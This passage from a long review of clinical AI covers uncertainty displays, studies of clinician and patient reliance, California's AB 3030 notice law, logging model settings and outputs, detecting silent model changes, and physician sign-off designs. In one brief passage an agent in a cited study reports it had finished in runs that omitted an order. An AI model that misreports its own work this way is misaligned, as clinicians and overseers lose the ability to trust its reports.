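Highlighting draws attention to particular words, often those with low token probabilities. It could help with long documents, where errors are few and scattered. In *Reverse Probing*, medical experts reviewed 100 discharge summaries written by a language model and marked an average of 1.14 passages per summary, about 2% of the text, as unsupported by the hospital record. Doctors' own summaries averaged 2.86 such passages, possibly because doctors add facts they know from elsewhere. However, highlighting based on token probabilities may mark a harmless choice of words and miss an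 error in words that had high probabilities.

A link to evidence lets the doctor check the recommendation itself, if the evidence covers all of it. *Verifiable by Construction* tested 14 models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. The best models backed 72% to 78% of their claims with exact quotations that fully supported them. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the rest had partial support, and searching the same guideline sections for better quotations raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. Even a perfect quotation may not settle the apixaban question, because a guideline that advises restarting "once bleeding is controlled" would fit both the six answers in favor of restarting now and the three in favor of restarting next week.

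A refusal prevents the doctor from leaning towards the majority answer, but it gives her the least information. Many tools never refuse. In an interview for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know". The three models that Yang and Wu compared often disagreed on whether to decide, ask or defer, so a refusal may depend as much on the model as on the patient.

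A model that first refuses to give a diagnosis, then gives one after the doctor supplies more information, can still be wrong. In 105 cases where Qwen, one of the three models, asked for more information, Yang and Wu gave it either a relevant fact or a random one. It named a diagnosis 68% of the time with the relevant fact and 57% with the random one, but it named the right diagnosis only 44% and 38% of the time. Both differences could be due to chance.

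In the apixaban case, listing the alternatives and naming the missing fact gives the doctor the most to act on. She can see that most of the disagreement is about timing and that an endoscopy report might resolve it.

### How clinicians respond to displayed confidence

There is little evidence on how clinicians respond to a language model's confidence score. The closest recent experiment used citations as the sign of reliability. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

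The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they reconsidered their answers with the model. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

The citations were a useful signal of whether the model was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, the model was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. The physicians relied on this signal, which helped them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

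| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supporting citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have differed in other ways.

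Experiments that showed clinicians a measure of uncertainty come from image-reading tools. The most informative is a randomised trial by Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice, which for half of the pharmacists included a chart of the software's uncertainty. The software made 50 predictions for each image with random parts of its network switched off, and the chart showed the spread of these predictions. This is similar to showing how a language model's answers vary between runs.

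The researchers lowered the software's accuracy from 98% to 79% so that the pharmacists would encounter enough errors. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Drug in the bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
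| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

When shown uncertainty, the pharmacists caught more wrong drugs but also rejected more correctly filled bottles, which slightly lowered overall accuracy. In 100 checks with the trial's mix of cases, they would accept about 1.2 wrong drugs instead of 2.3, and reject about 5.7 right drugs instead of 3.5. Displaying uncertainty is therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong drug does more than twice as much harm as an unnecessary second check, which it usually will.

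The result that matters most for safety has the weakest evidence. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles where the AI approved a wrong drug, so the 83.3% and 76.7% are each based on 30 decisions (25 and 23 correct). Chance could easily produce a difference of two decisions.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 US clinicians read breast ultrasound images with software that was right 81% of the time. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate when the software displayed high confidence, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. When it displayed low confidence, the clinicians agreed with it less and took longer. Everyone used the different displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

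In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw blood-cell images with a prediction and an uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After the researchers added explanations of the uncertainty, the experts became less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

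Statements of an AI's limits have been tested even less. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment on remote care for strep throat. Average trust was 4.65 for a display of the AI's performance figures and 4.95 for the Centor score, a familiar checklist. Because the AI's advice was always right, the experiment can't show whether performance figures help clinicians reject wrong advice.

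### How patients and the public respond

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on ways to display uncertainty. The participants were 192 US laypeople, all with a degree but no medical job. The researchers gave them eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

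None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy. Accuracy was 65.7% without any uncertainty information, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with scores for each step and 61.7% with a single score, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers with or without a display.

The formats did change behaviour. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because people took the unshaded words as confirmed. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers but also less likely to search the web, which they did on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without a display. The researchers suggest that a detailed breakdown can make further checking seem unnecessary.

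The displayed scores came from the model, and the researchers did not select them for quality. The experiment therefore tests the flawed scores a developer could easily add today. A well-calibrated score might do better.

Wording may matter as much as format. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

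In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a doctor whose description either mentioned using AI or did not. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy, even when the doctor used it only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when AI was not mentioned and 3.15 to 3.32 when it was. Clinics therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI unless the law requires it.

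Actual patients may be more relaxed about doctors using AI. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, 123 patients at a German ear, nose and throat clinic gave a median confidence rating of 5 both to doctors and to doctors who also use language models, but only 2 to language models alone. A notice that names the responsible doctor may therefore reduce trust less than one that mentions only the AI.

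Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, tested a fuller explanation on 120 patients awaiting surgery in Türkiye. A nurse spent five to seven minutes explaining to one group that AI information can be general or uncertain and that the care team remains responsible for decisions. A comparison group talked with a nurse for the same time about routine preparation. Anxiety scores were lower in the group told about AI (9.28) than in the comparison group (12.48).

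Anxiety fell by a meaningful amount in 80% of one group and 1.7% of the other. This effect should be interpreted cautiously because the gap is unusually large for one short conversation, and the patients knew which talk they had received and rated their own anxiety. Their care did not involve AI, so the trial does not show whether such a talk helps patients judge an AI answer.

Chatbots that patients use at home are inconsistent in giving basic disclaimers. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, 10% of ChatGPT's replies and 60% of Gemini's included a statement that the chatbot is not a medical professional. Someone who sees the disclaimer on only some answers might wrongly conclude that the others are safer.

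### What patient-notice laws require

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information. They must state in each message that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The law has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review.

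According to *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the notice must appear at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat or video. In an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end. *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that software developers may need to work with their clients to meet these requirements.

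The notice is unnecessary if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. An earlier draft, as the Medical Board of California (2024) described it that August, would have required a reviewed written message to state both that AI generated it and that a person reviewed it. The final exemption gives clinics an incentive to review messages, but patients then don't learn that AI was involved and can't tell a careful review from a quick glance.

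Suppose a clinic's software texts the woman in the apixaban case, "You can restart apixaban tonight." Under AB 3030, the text must include the AI notice and the contact details, but the clinic does not have to disclose that four out of ten runs gave different advice. If a licensed nurse reads and reviews the text before it goes out, it needs no notice.

The law also leaves out much of the AI use that affects patients. It applies to care providers, so it does not cover a person who asks a general chatbot at home. It also does not cover a doctor who consults a model privately and then gives her own advice. The Medical Board of California (2026) notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, although privacy laws may apply when doctors record a visit.

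An August 2026 document from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed AB 3030 as existing law. A newer California law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), deals with misleading professional titles and AI. Like AB 3030, it concerns who or what is speaking, and it aims to prevent people from mistaking software for a licensed professional. Neither law requires a warning that a particular answer is uncertain. Other states have their own rules, which hospitals there need to check.

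Even once the EU AI Act's duty to state a system's limitations applies, that information will go to the organisations that use the system rather than to their patients.

### Objections to showing uncertainty

People stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that users often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all carry a notice that they can make mistakes. This is a strong argument against relying on general notices, but warnings on selected answers are more informative. In the *Calibrated Evidence Inference* test, about 26% of the least confident fifth of answers were wrong, roughly ten times the error rate among the rest. If only that fifth had carried a warning, about one warning in four would have marked a real error. Clinicians who knew this would have a reason to keep reading the warnings.

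A miscalibrated score may be worse than none because it could mislead people, as convincing citations for wrong answers misled physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. Developers can test the display on local cases, repeat the test after every update, and remove the score if it fails.

They can also label the score by what it measures, such as "All 10 runs agreed" instead of "100% confidence". If the woman's notes wrongly state that her ulcer has healed, all ten runs may recommend restarting apixaban, and "100% confidence" would be dangerously misleading. The count would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the error, so the doctor also needs to see which facts the model used.

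The third objection is that patients can't do much with a probability. *Possible or Definite?* points out that they usually have no way to assess the evidence behind a statement and may take definite wording at face value. A message that advises restarting apixaban with 60% confidence leaves the woman to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed on her own. A better message would turn the doubt into an instruction: "Do not restart apixaban yet. We need to check whether your ulcer has healed. Call the clinic today on this number." For patients, the contact details that AB 3030 requires may be more useful than the notice about AI.

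Warnings can also shift blame from the supplier to clinicians. If a supplier marks a third of its tool's answers "low confidence", clinicians have to check them and take the blame for whatever they miss. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, call such a clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with a heat sink. In their simulated consultations on diabetes and childbirth, clinicians and the actors who played patients all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A hospital can limit the problem by agreeing in advance how many answers the tool may flag and by giving clinicians time to check them.

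## Recording settings, versions and outputs

Nobody can fairly divide the blame for a harmful recommendation between the clinician and the supplier without a record made at the time. An investigator has to establish what the system received, what it produced and what the clinician did with the result. A generative model may give a different answer if asked again later, so the hospital has to save the original output.

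### What a useful record contains

Suppose a hospital program drafts an order for a 71-year-old woman with a blood clot in her leg. The program's model recommends enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, and a doctor signs the draft. Two days later the patient has a serious bleed. The table shows the record of this order. The example is invented and is not clinical advice.

| Field | Sample entry | Why an investigator needs it |
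|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 08:14:22 | To match the run with laboratory results and software updates |
| Input | The doctor's request and the ward note, in full | A small change in wording can change the answer |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Version 12, full text | The doctor never sees these instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Two passages from the anticoagulation guideline, version 4 | The library may have changed since |
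| Tool calls | Weight 80 kg; kidney function 52 mL/min, sample of 3 October | To separate a wrong fact from wrong reasoning |
| Model and version | Identifier requested, and identifier returned | The service may have used another model |
| Decoding parameters | Temperature 0.2, top-p 1.0, seed not set | To check that the run used the approved settings |
| Software build | Order program 5.3.1 | The fault may lie outside the model |
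| Full output | "Enoxaparin 80 mg every 12 hours", with the stated reason, from all five runs | Nobody can count on generating it again |
| Uncertainty score | 5 of 5 runs agreed | To check whether the tool should have abstained |
| Reviewer | Ward doctor, draft opened at 08:14:40 | To identify who was responsible |
| Edits | None | To separate the model's errors from the doctor's |
| Final action | Signed at 08:15:03, first dose given at 09:10 | To confirm what reached the patient |

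The seed entry reads "not set" because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record the seed. A requested setting may also fail to take effect. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), which compared four models on intensive care diagnoses, specified a seed of 42 for all of them, but the researchers could not verify that the service running DeepSeek V3.1 supported it. A log should therefore mark such a setting as unconfirmed.

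The software also needs to log runs that produce no order. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, the agent still reported that it had finished in most of the Llama runs that left out an order. A hospital that logged only orders would have no record of these runs. Staff should not be able to alter an entry once the software has written it, especially after an incident.

### Why the output itself has to be stored

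Using the same settings can't guarantee the same output from a shared service, because rounding in the calculations can change with the server's load. Providers don't promise identical outputs in their documentation. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when the seed and every other part of the request stay the same. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code for its server configuration. If two replies have different fingerprints, a change to that configuration may explain why the answers differ.

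A matching fingerprint does not guarantee the same output. In *Reproducible output*, Microsoft offers only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling from the OpenAI models it sells access to through its cloud. An older version, *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, warned that answers often varied even when both the seed and the fingerprint matched.

OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. It has archived its 2023 guide to the feature, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, and its *Create chat completion* recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that Responses has no seed setting and that the older interface lists it as deprecated. Because this is a customer's report, a hospital should check the current documentation for its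 model.

Anthropic offers less control over sampling. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on the number of candidate tokens) to a value other than the default. Customers can instead choose an effort level, which affects how much the model writes while working towards an answer. The log should include both the effort level and the model version. Anthropic changed the number of tokens associated with each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" may have different meanings in records from April and August.

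Opus 5 also leaves its intermediate reasoning out of the reply by default, although customers can request a summary. Even if an investigator had the full reasoning, she could not treat it as an account of how the model chose the dose. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2024) caution in *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* that a model's written reasoning may not match its output.

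Customers can also let the service pass a refused request to a different model, in which case the log should record which model answered. If an agent uses tools, its software must return the reasoning blocks to Anthropic unmodified, even when their text is empty. An engineer may not be able to resume such a run from the middle if the log keeps only the readable text, so the software should save the raw reply.

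Even a complete record of the settings cannot be used to reproduce an output once the model is unavailable. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives a launch date of 16 April 2026 and commits to keeping the model available only until 16 April 2027. If a patient brings a claim in 2028, the model involved may be impossible to run outside Anthropic. For research on commercial systems, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs where possible, so that findings still make sense after the model changes, and this advice also suits hospitals.

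Public chat websites are the hardest to document. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) notes that neither ChatGPT's nor DeepSeek's website disclosed its default temperature. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) adds that these sites may use hidden system prompts and memories of earlier chats, which can make answers differ between users. If a doctor pastes a case into her own account, the hospital has almost nothing to investigate.

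### Reconstructing the incident

Using the enoxaparin record, the investigator can trace the recommendation to the kidney result. Treatment doses of enoxaparin are usually 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, but once a day when kidney function falls below 30 mL/min. The program used a result of 52 from 3 October, although the laboratory had released a newer result of 24 at 07:50 on 6 October, about 24 minutes before the run. The model applied the guideline correctly to the outdated result, and all five runs agreed because they used that same result. The hospital needs to repair the link to the laboratory, and a different model would probably have made the same recommendation.

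Other entries would have led to different conclusions. If the tool had returned 24 and the model had still written "every 12 hours", the error would be in the model's output. The investigator could then submit the saved input 100 times. Three wrong doses would suggest an occasional error, which comparing several runs might catch. If 97 were wrong, the error would recur on nearly every run, and the hospital would need a fixed rule that checks the dose against kidney function. If the model had drafted one dose a day and the edits field showed that the doctor changed it to two, the investigator would look into her reasons.

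Repeated runs made weeks after an incident measure the current system. If the supplier has updated the model since then, three errors in 100 runs may be a poor estimate of the error rate on the day of the incident. Test results from that week would be better evidence.

### Detecting a silent change

A hospital can collect that evidence by saving a set of test cases with known answers, together with the retrieved passages and tool results, and submitting the same material each week. Any change in the answers must then come from the model, the service or ordinary variation between runs.

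Suppose the set contains 200 medication cases and the hospital runs each one five times a week. These results are invented.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in 1,000 runs | 850 (85%) | 840 (84%) |
| Cases with the same answer in all five runs | 180 | 180 |
| Agreement between pairs of runs in the same week | 96% | 96% |

A manager who saw only this table would miss the change. When the software pairs each run from week 1 with each run of the same case from week 2, only 85% of the pairs agree. If the model had not changed, close to 96% should agree.

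The gap comes from 24 cases in which all five runs gave one answer in week 1 and all five gave another in week 2. Thirteen went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, so average accuracy barely changed. Chance is very unlikely to explain these switches. Even a model evenly split between two answers would switch this completely only 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). If all 200 cases were evenly split, the hospital could expect less than one such switch.

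This calculation assumes the runs are independent, so the hospital should spread them over several days and repeat the test before blaming the supplier. It should also check its own prompt and software build. If the change is real, the hospital should first review the 13 newly wrong cases. If most of them involve kidney disease, it could stop using the tool for patients with that condition while it investigates.

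Another 15 cases were wrong in every run in both weeks, which only the known answers can reveal.

The test would cost about $50 for 1,000 runs on Claude Opus 5 at the prices in Anthropic's guide, assuming 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per run. Writing 200 realistic cases and agreeing on the answers would cost far more, and experts have to revise those answers when guidelines change.

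### What researchers have to report, and what they do report

A published accuracy figure is of little use to a hospital buying an AI system unless the hospital knows which version the researchers tested and whether they asked each question once or ten times. Several reporting guidelines now cover these details.

Miao and colleagues wrote MI-CLAIM-GEN, a checklist for clinical research with generative models. They want researchers to publish every prompt they tested, word for word, with its performance. Researchers should choose the prompt using different cases from those in the final test, since otherwise the result may overstate its performance. They also call for continued monitoring in clinical use.

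TRIPOD-LLM, published in July 2024, extends an older guideline for prediction models and has 19 main items and 50 subitems. MI-CLEAR-LLM, published that September, is narrower and deals with how researchers select and query a model. In the 2025 update, Park and colleagues explain that a name such as "gpt-4o" is insufficient because the website could have been using any of three dated versions, so researchers should also give the date of their queries. They cite a radiology study in which replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in a request to grade liver findings changed the outputs substantially.

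The update also requires researchers to state how many times they ran each question and how they combined the answers. Suppose a model is right in 40% of independent runs. Researchers who ask each question five times and count any right answer as a success would report 92% accuracy, while those who take the majority answer from the same runs would report about 32%.

Newer checklists cover particular tasks. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) has 24 items for studies of medical summaries and makes a check for hallucinations mandatory.

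Audits have found large gaps in what medical studies report. In *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025) examined 159 studies from leading journals. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 246 radiology studies. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* (2026) covers 43 studies.

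| Share of studies that reported | Leading journals | Radiology | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 97% | 28% | 77% |
| Date of queries | 51% | 36% | 19% |
| Full prompt | 49% | 41% | 28% |
| Number of runs, or repeated runs | 16% | 23% | 12% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 15% | 17% | 12% |

The auditors defined some items differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. For example, the 15% for leading journals refers to studies that clearly documented how they handled randomness. The 17% comes from Suh and colleagues' table, but their text gives 13.8%. The wide gap in the first row may reflect a stricter standard, because Suh's team looked for the exact version. All 18 radiology studies in Ko's sample reported a version of some kind.

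The lower rows matter more for variable output, and the audits agree on them. Most studies did not report how many times they asked each question, so readers can't tell whether a second run would give the same result. Of the 51 radiology studies that did repeat their questions, only 28 analysed how well the answers agreed.

Suh and colleagues found no improvement in these items after TRIPOD-LLM appeared, and the share of studies with full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is weak evidence that guidelines fail, because the audit ended in December 2024 and many of the later papers must have been written before July.

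*Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (Canpolat, Aksu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of good reporting. It gives the full prompt and the date of the queries, 17 February 2026. The researchers used default settings and deliberately ran each of ten cases only once per model, because clinicians usually ask only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first in nine cases, which is too consistent to be explained by lucky runs. But single runs can't show how often any of the three models would give a dangerous answer if the same case were run repeatedly.

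Good reporting does not guarantee that others can repeat a result. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and had published supporting materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five had results that could be fully reproduced. The guidelines therefore recommend publishing logs of interactions with the model as well as the settings.

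### Linking the log to the patient's record

A hospital log is more useful if other systems can read it. FHIR, the data format used on the test server in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, has a record type called Provenance that links an item of health data, such as a medication order, to the people and devices involved, their roles, the sources and the time. For the enoxaparin order, the hospital could list the model as the device that drafted it and the doctor as the person who approved it. A pharmacist at another hospital could then see that a model had drafted the order.

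FHIR's Provenance record type has no dedicated fields for temperature, seed or prompts, so a Provenance entry would have to point to the hospital's fuller log. The software must also store the original draft separately, or no one will be able to see what the doctor changed. A related record type, AuditEvent, covers who opened or changed a record.

### The costs of keeping records

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping these records. OpenAI's rule of thumb is four characters per token, so a run with 50,000 tokens of notes and guidelines takes up about 200 kilobytes. A hospital with 2,000 such runs a day would need roughly 150 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop.

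Privacy is a bigger problem, because each entry copies part of a patient's chart into a second place where someone could steal or misuse it. Removing names helps, but Palacios and colleagues found that automated tools also delete text they should keep, and a missing dose could ruin an investigation. It is safer to keep the clinical text intact, replace the patient's identity with a code, and let very few people hold the key.

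Hospitals then have to decide when to delete the log. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for many injury claims. In England, a person injured as a child can usually sue until the age of 21. Keeping everything that long would increase the damage from a data breach, so a hospital might keep full entries for orders that reached patients and delete discarded drafts sooner.

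Detailed logs also create legal risk. If four runs had recommended enoxaparin twice a day and one had recommended it once a day, the patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital's own system had produced the safer dose and nobody had looked at it. Showing the doctor the disagreement would have been a better defence than deleting the fifth run. The timestamps could also hurt the doctor, because they show that she signed 23 seconds after opening the draft but not that 14 others were waiting. Recording the length of her queue would give a fairer picture.

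A log protects patients only if someone reads it. At five minutes per entry, reading the logs of 2,000 runs a day would take 167 hours of staff time daily. Software can pick out the entries most likely to matter, such as those where a doctor changed the dose, the model identifier was unexpected, or the run ended without an order and the doctor then wrote one by hand. None of these filters would catch a wrong dose that the model gives in every run and doctors routinely accept. To find that, a pharmacist has to check a random sample of unedited orders against the patients' charts.

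## Human approval before an action takes effect

By the time a pharmacist finds a wrong dose in the logs, a patient has usually taken it. Sign-off, in which an accountable clinician records approval before an output takes effect, should stop the dose earlier. Whether it does depends on which drafts the clinician sees, what the software shows with them, and how often the clinician notices a mistake.

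### From draft to order

Suppose a 67-year-old man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure sends his clinic a week of home readings, which average 158/92. The clinic's program reads his message and his record overnight. In this invented example, which is not clinical advice, a sign-off gate works as follows:

1. The model proposes two actions. It drafts a reminder to bring his blood pressure monitor to the next visit, and an order to raise lisinopril from 10 to 20 mg a day.
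2. Ordinary software classes each action by impact, using a fixed list. Reminders are low-impact and every dose change is high-impact.
3. The reminder goes out at once. Staff read a random sample of such reminders each week.
4. The dose change waits in the queue of a named doctor, and the software will not send it to the pharmacy without her approval.
5. The doctor opens the draft and sees his current dose, the home readings and his latest blood results. His potassium is 5.7 mmol/L, which is above the normal range, and lisinopril can raise it further.
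6. She can approve, edit or reject the order. She rejects it and asks for a repeat blood test.
7. The software sends only what she approved, and records her decision.

Because a model's output can vary between runs, a model that classified its own actions might rate the same dose change high-impact in one run and low-impact in the next. For the same reason, the approval has to apply to one stored draft. If the program ran the model again after the doctor approved 20 mg, the new draft might order 40 mg, so any change to the text should cancel the approval. If nobody opens the draft in time, the software should pass it to another doctor instead of sending it.

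An approval step can stop only the actions submitted to it. If the man had also reported chest pain and the model had proposed nothing, the doctor would have had nothing to review, much as with the missing orders in Bellibatlu and colleagues' study. The program should therefore have to record a decision not to send someone to hospital as an item ("no urgent visit needed") for the doctor to sign.

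### Where to put the reviewer

Having reviewers approve every item before it takes effect is only one way to use them. Suppose a system writes 10,000 drafts, 200 of them (2%) would harm a patient, and reviewers catch 60% of the harmful drafts they read.

| Design | Drafts that reviewers read | Harmful drafts stopped in time | Harmful drafts that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every draft first | 10,000 | 120 | 80 |
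| Review every draft afterwards | 10,000 | 0 | 200 (reviewers later find 120) |
| Check a random 10% before release | 1,000 | 12 | 188 |
| Escalate the least certain 20% | 2,000 | 72 | 128 |

The last row assumes that the least certain fifth of the drafts contains 120 of the 200 harmful ones.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes services that use several of these designs. K Health, a virtual clinic, has a chatbot interview patients but issues no prescription without a physician's approval. Alan, a French health company, assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo. The practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on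 a reply.

Reviewing actions after they take effect is suitable when staff can reverse them before they do harm, as with a referral to the wrong clinic. Checking a sample of drafts stops few errors but shows roughly how common they are. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss some errors. For example, if a sample of 1,000 drafts contains 20 harmful ones and reviewers catch 12, they will report a rate of 1.2% instead of 2%.

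Escalation by uncertainty makes the best use of reviewers' time. In the example, reviewers stop 3.6 harmful drafts for every 100 they read, compared with 1.2 when they read everything. But nobody reads the other 8,000 drafts, so even perfect reviewers would miss the 80 harmful ones among them.

Reviewing only the most uncertain drafts misses errors that the model repeats in every run, because those drafts have zero semantic entropy and go to the bottom of the list. Escalating 40% of drafts instead of 20% would add the next least certain ones but still leave the most confident errors unread. Lowering the temperature can make the problem worse, because it shortens the review queue without necessarily reducing mistakes. A hospital that sorts by uncertainty therefore also needs to review a random sample of confident drafts and require approval for high-impact actions, however certain the model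 appears.

### Google's test of advice held for approval

Google has run the most detailed test of a human sign-off requirement for a medical chatbot. Its experimental system, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), talks with patients about their symptoms. Vedadi and colleagues built a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which interviews patients but may not offer them an individual diagnosis or treatment.

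A second model screens each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the model tries up to three times to rewrite it. When the interview ends, another component writes a structured note with an assessment and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later opens the note, the draft and the full transcript side by side. She can edit the note and the draft, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

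The researchers tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario with g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three worked under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of 19 physicians rated the results.

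The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Review took about 40% less physician time than complete consultations by text had taken in an earlier Google study. The panel rated the combined work of interviewer and reviewer favourably in 68.3% of scenarios for g-AMIE, 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 35.0% for the early-career physicians.

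The approval step was therefore workable, but there was little sign that the review improved the advice. The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four scenarios and reduced it in 13. The panel also judged that in 43.3% of scenarios the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. G-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so edits could worsen them more than improve them. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not contact the patient directly. The reviewers and the panel may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly, and the ratings may not have captured the value of those corrections. In one case, g-AMIE had missed pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed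 gallbladder as less likely.

Google's own staff ran the study, with actors instead of patients. G-AMIE also handled each scenario only once, so the results can't show whether a second interview would have produced the same draft for the physician to sign.

Google has since tried AMIE on real patients, with a different form of oversight. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version told patients directly about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and had instructions to stop it if she saw a risk of clinical harm, a danger to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or a request to end the session. Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

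No physician had to stop a chat. By the rule of three, a stop might still be necessary in up to about 3% of similar conversations. Clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems, so the result does not apply to those cases. Live supervision is suitable for a trial, but it requires a physician's full attention for the whole conversation, which is too much physician time for routine use.

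### Penda Health's traffic lights

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the roles. The clinician writes the plan and a language model checks it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. When one of them finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model replies with one of three colours:

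- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and she can choose whether to read them.
- Red means a possible safety problem. She has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but she can keep her plan.

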